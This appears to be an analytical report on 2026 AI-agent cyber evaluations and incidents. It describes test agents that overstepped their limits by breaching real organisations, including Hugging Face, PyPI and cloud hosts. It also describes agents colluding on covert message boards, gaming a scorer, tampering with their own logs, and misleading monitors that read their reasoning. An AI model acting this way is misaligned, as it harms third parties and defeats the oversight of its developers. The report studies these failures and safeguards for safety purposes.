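How long an agent can usefully work depends partly on its token budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on AISI's first two ranges with different budgets. Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing used, and the study saw no plateau. If T is the number of tokens, the relationship has the form

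performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(T)

where a and b depend on the model and the test. Each tenfold increase in tokens then adds about the same amount, b. For example, an agent that completes 8 steps with one million tokens and 12 with ten million would complete about 16 with a hundred million. (These numbers are illustrative.) Each further step costs more than the last, but the agent keeps advancing.

SandboxEscapeBench shows a similar pattern, with each tenfold increase in tokens adding a similar share of successful escapes. Under the simple formula for repeated attempts, ten times as many attempts would give nearly ten times the chance of success as long as that chance is small. Variation between tasks can explain the difference, because the gains will be similar if about as many tasks need between one and ten million tokens as need between ten and a hundred million.

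The average curve is therefore a poor guide for a deployer with one sandbox. Marchand and colleagues note that success against an individual weakness need not rise smoothly, and that repeated failures at one budget do not show that the weakness can't be exploited. An agent may make no visible progress for millions of tokens and then succeed.

The same problem affects any test that ends too early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on joint work with Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter tasks to keep results comparable over time, but says this understates their ability. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that limit, and did the same on the sixth when AISI removed the limit. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still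 improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit.

Zero Energy shows that agents can also make progress over long periods of real time. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Each of these works out at roughly $10 an hour. Many organisations could afford that, so cost alone is unlikely to stop an agent within a day or two unless the deployer sets a limit.

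The drop from 42.6 to 15.4 hours also gives defenders less time to react. If a security team works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., nobody is watching for 16 hours overnight. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would fit within that gap, whereas GPT-6 Astra's would extend into the next working day. This assumes a network like Zero Energy and an agent that starts as the team leaves.

Some models give up well before their budget runs out. In SandboxEscapeBench's original runs, GPT-5.2 stopped early in 92% of its failed attempts, while Opus 4.5 always continued to the limit. When the GPT models stopped early, they sometimes refused the task or said it was impossible. Persistence therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model.

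### Tests without defenders

The tests of ability provide little evidence about whether an agent would succeed before being detected, because almost none of them include anyone who could stop it. AISI's first two ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. SandboxEscapeBench had no monitoring. Zero Energy added automated protection software but had no security team or other system to investigate an alarm and respond.

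In a real company, defenders would have 15 hours to notice an intrusion that lasts 15 hours, so GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes cannot be used to estimate how often it would defeat a staffed network. An agent that had to avoid attention might work more slowly, give up some routes or fail altogether. But defenders might also rarely recognise what it is doing.

There is little evidence on this last possibility. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect agents to vary their behaviour enough to escape detection methods designed for conventional attacks, and to blend in with the legitimate agents that companies already run. But these are forecasts, and they write that knowledge of how hostile agents behave is "almost entirely lacking". They also cite research suggesting that even modest improvements in detection could sharply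 reduce an attacker's chance of success.

In April 2026, AISI said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Three months later, its security team had to respond to a real incident.

### When nobody asks for an attack

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 comparison of two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. The agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations.

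AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close to causing harm and that human vigilance prevented it. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox, and none needed to, because the internet connection was already open.

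Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (about 3%), and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The Mythos 5 figure is less reliable because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

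The conditions made overstepping more likely. The agents had a hacking task, and AISI had not explicitly told them to leave outside systems and people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI could not determine when the agents understood that their targets were real, so the result does not show that they would knowingly harm people.

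The unauthorised actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, about three days after the first of them, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The alert came from AISI's general monitoring, and AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. By October it had added live monitoring and tighter internet controls and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

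OpenAI has since built a test of the same tendency, after its own incident at Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in products, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test, trained the models and reported the result, so a similar test by an outside organisation would be valuable. The improvement is still large, and GPT-6 Astra is much better at breaking into networks, so greater skill does not by itself imply a stronger inclination to misuse it.

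Rates are much lower when the work resembles everyday programming. Socket reports on an OpenAI simulation that used coding tasks from the company's own staff's work with Codex. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, or about one per 1,600. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. At Astra's rate, an organisation that gave it 10,000 similar tasks a month would expect about six such flags.

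GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in nearly half of the attempts in one test, in 3% of runs in another, and in roughly one task in 740 in a third, assuming it ran as many tasks as Astra. The tests count different things, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the spread is too wide for a single number to describe the model's inclination to overstep. A hard task with no permitted solution appears to lead to far more misbehaviour than ordinary coding.

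## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked to. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a secret text, called a flag, as proof. The agents overstepped on a much larger scale than those in AISI's tests. Unlike in most controlled tests, staff at two companies could notice the activity and stop it.

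### Three investigations

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, was the first published account. It reported an intrusion by an AI agent and said that the company did not yet know which model was behind it. A technical timeline followed on 27 July, and Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, mostly from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, and matched them with Hugging Face's own records. They did much of this with an open-weight model on their own hardware, because the safety filters on commercial models blocked requests that contained attack material. The investigation produced a detailed record of what happened to Hugging Face's systems, but the company could only infer why, since it did not have the agents' reasoning.

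OpenAI's report of 26 August covers April to July and draws on internal logs, the models' written reasoning and their training records. OpenAI investigated itself but brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check the main findings.

The third account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices without payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI also limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove confidential information from their report.

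Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the three researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion, do most of the reading. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline and used the outside researchers' findings in its own report. The researchers did not see that report before publication or check its claims. All three accounts describe the same sequence of events, but Hugging Face's timeline refers to a single agent, while the transcripts show that hundreds took part.

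### From missing files to an outage

On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that relied on files on Google Drive. The task was unintentionally impossible because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried and failed to reach the files through the package service, which supplied software to the sandboxes. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note in the same service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 13 May, other agents began to find such notes and add their own.

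OpenAI had intended to isolate these agents from one another, but it had given them a shared login for the package service, which let them exchange notes without breaking into anything. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet, partly by using what they had learned from the notes. This had begun with a spreadsheet and a biology file, without any hacking task.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. Their traffic overloaded it, and it stopped working late on 4 July. Staff investigated the next day, discovered the takeover, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They rebuilt the service, removed the shared login from new work and blocked the routes the agents had used. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

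### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The repair held for less than two days. The rebuilt service went online at 01:16 on 6 July (all times are UTC). Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that afternoon, but an agent succeeded at 00:06 on 8 July.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents after the restart, and some again found a way to leave each other notes. Wijk and colleagues trace the main message board to an agent that had concluded its task was impossible and, late on 8 July, asked any other agents for ideas. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part, only a few percent of those launched.

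On 9 July, agents took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as their outside base. The next day, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on Saturday 11 July, the same agent discovered how to make Hugging Face's dataset-processing service reveal private files, including production credentials. Hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join in. About 700 took part in total, including over 90% of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack.

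At 16:07 that day, an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face production server. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), which draws on Hugging Face's timeline, reports that the agents took 4 hours and 53 minutes to get from the first foothold to full control of cluster machines. According to OpenAI, the agents went on to run commands on 41 production servers and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and the last action it recovered was at 14:14.

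The known damage was small compared with the access the agents had. The only customer content that Hugging Face found they had read was in five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. The agents were able to change source code, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the software it publishes. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that such findings are limited, since logs that show no bulk copying do not prove that no data was taken. Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to SANS's *SEC536*, a course on testing AI systems.

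The intrusion ended partly by luck. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and all eleven that the investigators had identified as main coordinators were gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some unrelated process killed them, but could not establish the cause. Activity had already fallen when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, so the case does not show how its defenders would have done against the whole group.

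### Administrator access inside OpenAI

OpenAI's tests kept running after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion. On 13 July, agents had regained administrator rights over OpenAI's package service. On 19 July, other agents broke out of a container, took control of the machine it ran on and became administrators of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data.

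In a separate run that day, agents using a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the agents that first break in is therefore not enough if later agents can still reach the tools left behind.

### Answers or the scoring system

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", and its August report gives much the same motive.

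Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold information about how their attempts would be scored. Within hours of finding one another, agents on the board had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags and could produce the correct one for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. Most of the agents' work on the board before the attack was aimed at fooling this scorer. As part of that work, they also tampered with records of their own actions, though the researchers found only small and obvious tests of this.

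They were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

To study the attackers' motives, the researchers had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The classifiers labeled 97 as wanting to learn about the scorer or gain access to it, and 89 as wanting to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. When limited to one main motive per agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the categories overlap because an agent might want old transcripts either to learn about the scorer or to find solutions. Their explanation is still the more convincing one because it accounts for why agents that already had correct flags went on to attack another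 company.

If the agents had only wanted answers, keeping the answers off the internet would have removed their reason to attack. But agents looking for anything useful about a scorer have no obvious point at which to stop. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers had only a vague hope of finding something new in old logs, and noted that it had budget left and could "help broader ecosystem".

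### Impossible tasks and persistence

Many of the agents had no legitimate way to succeed. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved:

(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47

A task that no model has solved may still be possible. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. The share of tasks that no model has solved is smaller, so either the estimate is too high or models have solved some tasks in ways the designers did not intend.

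Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Some had reasoning budgets far larger than those in OpenAI's products. Because OpenAI set the budgets, this is better evidence than a comparison with agents that happened to run for a long time, since those would mostly be agents with hard tasks. The evidence would be weaker if OpenAI had given harder tasks larger budgets, which its report does not discuss.

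A likely explanation is that an agent tries the obvious permitted approaches first. If none of them can work and the agent does not give up, more and more of the remaining approaches break the rules. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Training had also encouraged this behaviour. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. In one training task, the model had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The model gained full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced this model.

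A larger budget therefore gave an agent more attempts and also made it more likely to start trying to get out. This matters outside hacking tests because ordinary work often includes tasks that cannot be done as stated, such as when a file is missing or a link is dead, as in the two tasks from May.

### What the missing safeguards changed

OpenAI switched off the safety filters used in its products and gave the agents only short, general standing instructions, whereas the instructions in Codex tell the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments with ExploitGym after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure outside its task "can drop over 100x" with the harness and instructions used in production. The production system that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps in each run that OpenAI checked.

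The case is therefore poor evidence of how often OpenAI's products would behave this way. However, the hundredfold figure is relative, and the word "can" suggests that the reduction was not always so large. A hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and a single agent found both the credentials and the first route to Hugging Face's private files. The production instructions also work by changing what the model tries to do, so they would not have closed the routes through the package service to any agent that tried them anyway.

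### Missed chances to stop the agents

Around 26 May, well before the activity reached Hugging Face, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not describe any action to stop this.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected something scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The responders had identified nearly the whole problem, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. It continued for another week, until the outage.

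The outage gave staff another chance to respond, and this time they acted within the day. They treated the incident as a compromised server and repaired the server. Responders had identified the contact between agents eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise what it meant. OpenAI restarted the same kind of evaluation two days after discovering the takeover.

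Hugging Face also missed signals. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several of its security systems raised alerts, but nobody prioritized them enough or connected them during the attack. The busiest period fell on a weekend. Hugging Face itself eventually detected the intrusion, using a language model to sort through its alerts. It has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day.

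On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. It had not yet connected the intrusion with its own tests. The connection emerged on 20 July, after an alert inside OpenAI had led investigators to some stolen Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that it already had, a moment Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI's first public statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, though the internal alert came six days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion.

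The table gives the response delay for each sign of trouble. The time of Hugging Face's first alert is not public, so its row starts when its servers first revealed private data.

| First sign | What ended the activity | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: OpenAI team sees the board and internet access | OpenAI takes the package service offline on 5 July | About 40 days |
| 27 June: alert about network scanning | The same shutdown | About 8 days |
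| 5 July: alert after the outage | The same shutdown | Less than a day |
| 11 July, 04:38: Hugging Face servers reveal private data | Hugging Face cuts off access on 13 July | At most about 58 hours |
| 19 July, 12:03: alert about unusual account activity | OpenAI begins stopping runs at 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The last delay was short compared with the others, but most of the serious damage that day happened during it. The agents read the stored secrets at 14:43, gained control of the host machine at 15:59 and created a privileged program on the cluster at 16:35. In AISI's incident later the same month, staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. A response that fast on 19 July would have come before all three steps.

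In Hugging Face's records, the agents took 7,677 actions on 11 July, 44% of the total, or about 320 an hour. At that rate, they could take almost 1,800 actions during a delay of 5 hours and 34 minutes. In the illustrative model used earlier, a persistent agent has a 9% chance of success if defenders can stop it instantly, and 1,800 further attempts raise that chance to about 85%. Real actions are not independent attempts, and many of these repeated or built on earlier ones, so the 85% figure only shows that a delay of a few hours can be long for a group of agents.

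OpenAI says the monitoring it now runs on models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But in June, people investigated an alert from a tool and let the run continue because they judged it acceptable. An earlier page would have helped only if whoever received it had stopped the test.

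### How the five claims hold up

The agents could act in the same ways as human intruders. At OpenAI they began with a shell inside the network, as a deployed agent does. At Hugging Face they first had to find a way in. According to noze, they then moved between systems more by using stolen or forged identities than by exploiting software flaws. One stolen credential gave them administrator rights over several clusters because Hugging Face had misconfigured the account it belonged to.

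They were also skilled enough to find several previously unknown flaws, including in a service that OpenAI had just repaired, but their success depended heavily on trying many things. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company's assessment that a capable human could have found the same weaknesses, and that most of the agents' actions "went nowhere". Hugging Face considers the volume of actions the new difficulty for defenders, because the successful path was hidden among thousands of failures.

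Because the agents shared notes and a message board, the campaign could continue after any one of them stopped. Agents ran out of budget, and their working environments were short-lived. Before its own budget ran out, the agent that had started the message board passed its notes to a newer one with the same task and a larger budget. The newer agent went on to direct much of the work. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board during the repair of 5–6 July, but other agents had built a new one by 8 July.

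Of the five claims, this incident best supports the one about parallel work. After one agent discovered the first weakness at Hugging Face, another reproduced it and posted instructions, and hundreds could use it within hours. Agents divided the work and developed conventions for asking others to wait or for vetoing a plan. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody did. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, but they could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. During the period studied, the group never achieved its main aim of fooling the scorer.

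The agent's behavior does not fit hostile intent well. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that simulates the action without carrying it out. Restraint may not have been the only reason, since an intruder can also use a simulation to learn what an account can do.

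The agents disregarded limits they understood. Many noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. The researchers searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

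Hugging Face could not see any of this reasoning at the time. It treated the intrusion as an attack and reported it to law enforcement. It would have needed the same access controls and monitoring if the agents had been hostile.

### Poor engineering or a new kind of actor

OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". On this reading, defenders face a new kind of actor, and attackers will soon use such groups deliberately. The other reading is that OpenAI ran hacking tests in a badly designed environment and ignored the warnings.

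Much of the evidence supports the second reading. OpenAI gave supposedly isolated agents a shared service with a shared login, set them tasks that nobody had shown to be possible, and turned off safeguards without adding monitoring that could quickly stop a run. According to noze, three ordinary misconfigurations at Hugging Face turned a limited break-in into a serious one. Dubach also considers it weak to explain the intrusion by the model alone, because tools, identities and other systems surround it. The intrusion would probably not have happened if the on-call staff had stopped the run on 27 June and paused such tests until they understood the message board.

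Schneier compares the case to the Morris Worm, a self-spreading program that a graduate student released in 1988 and that disrupted much of the early internet. He describes both as experiments that escaped the lab, and asks why American prosecutors are not charging OpenAI under computer fraud law. The comparison holds for responsibility, which stays with whoever ran the experiment. But unlike the worm, which could use only the methods its author had written into it, the agents looked for new methods when defenders blocked the old ones.

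The engineering reading has the most difficulty explaining how the agents got out again. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI followed good practice for a break-in by removing the shared credential, blocking the vulnerable routes, restricting what agents could request and rebuilding the server. Agents found another way out through the same service in less than 48 hours. A defender of the engineering reading can reply that OpenAI's mistake was to keep the service connected at all, and that stricter isolation would have held. That may be right, but anyone who argues this is already treating the agents as an opponent that will search any remaining connection until it finds a flaw.

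OpenAI has a reason to emphasise novelty, since its mistakes look less avoidable if the agents were unprecedented. But its report describes those mistakes in detail, and Hugging Face, which had no such reason, also concluded that the scale of the activity was new. Wijk and colleagues add that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so OpenAI's training and setup are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Poor engineering best explains why the agents had a way out and why nobody stopped them for so long, but not why a group with no human direction could use that opening to take control of another company's servers over a weekend.

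## Other incident reports from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted other developers to search their own records, and several found that their models had attacked real organisations too. Comparing these cases requires knowing who set the goal, whether the agent broke through a boundary or found none, which safeguards were on, and who noticed the attack.

### Anthropic's four incidents

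Anthropic began its search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, a fourth incident, from January 2026, was found in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

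In all four incidents, the model was working on a capture-the-flag challenge from Irregular, the testing company. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. No prompt listed the systems the model was allowed to attack. The models had received their normal safety training, but Anthropic had switched off the anti-hacking filters it uses in its products, as is standard in such tests. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

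In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target, which made the task impossible. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. It then got into an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it spent about 1,800 actions failing to break into the intended target, then found a company with nearly the same name on the open internet, downloaded user records and deleted an account. An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It then scanned about 9,000 other targets, broke into one company's system, and stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

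Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed. To open an account, it looked for a phone number and tried to get money to pay for one, then found a free email service that PyPI accepted. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

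PyPI's automatic checks removed the package within an hour. Otherwise, nobody seems to have noticed anything at the time. Anthropic reached two of the first three affected organisations in July, and neither had detected the activity. Anthropic discovered the earliest of those three incidents about three months after it happened, and the January incident after about seven months. By then the runs had ended on their own, because the agents ran out of budget or time, lost access or, in one case, stopped voluntarily.

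### Whether the models knew the targets were real

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. The models had been told that nothing was real, and their written reasoning mostly repeated this. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

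The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies labelled 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified about 1% as real in its reasoning. The model could therefore recognise a real system, but rarely did so when the conclusion would have interfered with its plan.

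Anthropic also reran the incident from chosen points with altered evidence. When the reruns started just before the model committed to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it went on to act outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. The model stopped using its original route to PyPI only when a line stated outright that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

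When the last thing the model had read was a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90% of reruns. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. An instruction that loses half its effect after three of the model's actions is a weak control on a run of 2,000 actions.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It answered yes 89% of the time when asked whether the company was real, but 75% of the time it also answered that it was authorised to access the system. When Anthropic asked who had authorised it, it answered every time that nobody had. It attacked or explored the real site in about 69% of unaltered reruns. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to about 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero.

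When Anthropic replayed the moment at which the internal model had decided to stop, the model backed off within ten more actions in only 5.5% of reruns. The original decision had looked like the most reassuring behaviour in the July report, which cautiously suggested that newer models might respond better. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would still be attacking after 100 actions in about 57% of such runs. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might never stop in some runs.

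But when Anthropic reran the task and told the same model that it could stop without penalty if the environment had failed, the model quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times. Much of the persistence in these two cases therefore came from test environments that offered no working way to quit, which is unlike the determination that NIST attributes to an advanced persistent threat.

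These experiments are limited because replaying an incident from the middle gives the model a history of bad behaviour to continue. Anthropic was also judging its own products, and it used other models to grade most of the results. It has signed an agreement that gives METR wide access for an independent investigation.

Simulated versions of the tests give a rough comparison of the models. In capture-the-flag tasks whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The models' reasoning in these runs always treated at least part of the situation as fake, correctly, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic also tested the models on ordinary programming tasks that no agent could finish without crossing a sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 attempted to cross it in 59% of runs,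 Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic says it was a mistake to train Mythos 5 without some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure. It had left them out partly because they seemed to make the model lazy.

### Safeguards that would have mattered

Anthropic ran its product safeguards over the records of the first three incidents. The filters against hacking would have blocked all three near the start because the prompts openly described an attack, so this result is little evidence of how the filters would handle an agent whose task begins innocently. Auto mode, which judges individual actions, is a better guide to everyday use. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because auto mode's instructions tell it to allow legitimate capture-the-flag exercises.

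A third safeguard is a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, including the model's reasoning. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and kept only the actions and their results, the share rose to about 50%. OpenAI now also monitors its models' reasoning, and Mythos 5's case shows how such a monitor can fail even when the model isn't trying to deceive it. Monitoring of human intruders doesn't have this weakness, because it relies only on their actions.

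### The same fault at Meta, OpenAI and Google

Irregular's environments also led to incidents involving other developers' models. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website whose domain happened to match the name of a fictional target. A week later, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement very brief and vague. Meta told Fortune that it would publish a full retrospective.

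Google's cases date from May but became public only in September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini broke into three companies' systems while looking for information that belonged to a fictional company with a real company's name. In one case it guessed passwords until one worked, and in the other two it used credentials found in public code collections. Google says the model stopped each time after determining that the systems belonged to real companies.

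Google did not consider this misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) quotes Google's reason for not disclosing the incidents earlier, which was that "the model acted appropriately" and reportedly took no information. Gemini stopped only after it had broken in, though that was better than carrying on, as Opus 4.7 had done. Three stops in three cases are also compatible with a true stopping rate as low as about 37%, at 95% confidence, and Anthropic's reruns showed how misleading a single stop can be.

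Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the choice of name to human oversight and says the name led models to consider attacking the real domain in only a small fraction of cases. According to Calcalist, the prompts gave internal addresses for the simulated target, and most runs kept to them. Sabin's source said Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on how the tests should run, which left each side unclear about the other's safeguards.

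The nine incidents, four from Anthropic, three from Google and one each from Meta and OpenAI, are not independent pieces of evidence, because they involve the same testing company and similar mistakes. Some may also involve the same victim, since Opus 4.7 found user accounts in the real company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created. The incidents do show that models from four developers will attack a real target if a hacking task leads them to it, though how far they go seems to depend on the model.

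### ROME and the look of an ordinary break-in

Almost nobody was watching during the Irregular incidents, so they reveal little about how an agent's activity looks to a security team. An earlier case from a team linked to Alibaba reveals more. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced the team's ROME agent, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a burst of alerts about the servers where the agent was training. The alerts flagged attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. Staff first treated them as a conventional security incident, such as an outside break-in or badly configured network controls.

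The alerts recurred at irregular intervals. Staff compared the alert times with the training records and found that the alerts came while the agent was running commands. Without instructions to do so, the agent had opened a connection from a cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone in past the firewall, and had used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

This incident is good evidence that an agent and an intruder can look alike to a defender. The firewall classified traffic of a kind that intruders produce. The team could tell the two apart because it was running the agent and had a record of its commands. A company on the receiving end, such as Hugging Face in July, has no such record. However, the paper's account is short and does not establish why the agent started mining.

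### Agents that people direct

In other cases, people chose the targets and used agents to carry out much of the attack. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

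The operators chose the targets and built a system in which several copies of Claude explored networks, tested weaknesses, collected credentials and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at a few points, such as to decide whether to move from exploration to attack or which data to take. Their smaller share of the work therefore included most of the decisions about who would be harmed.

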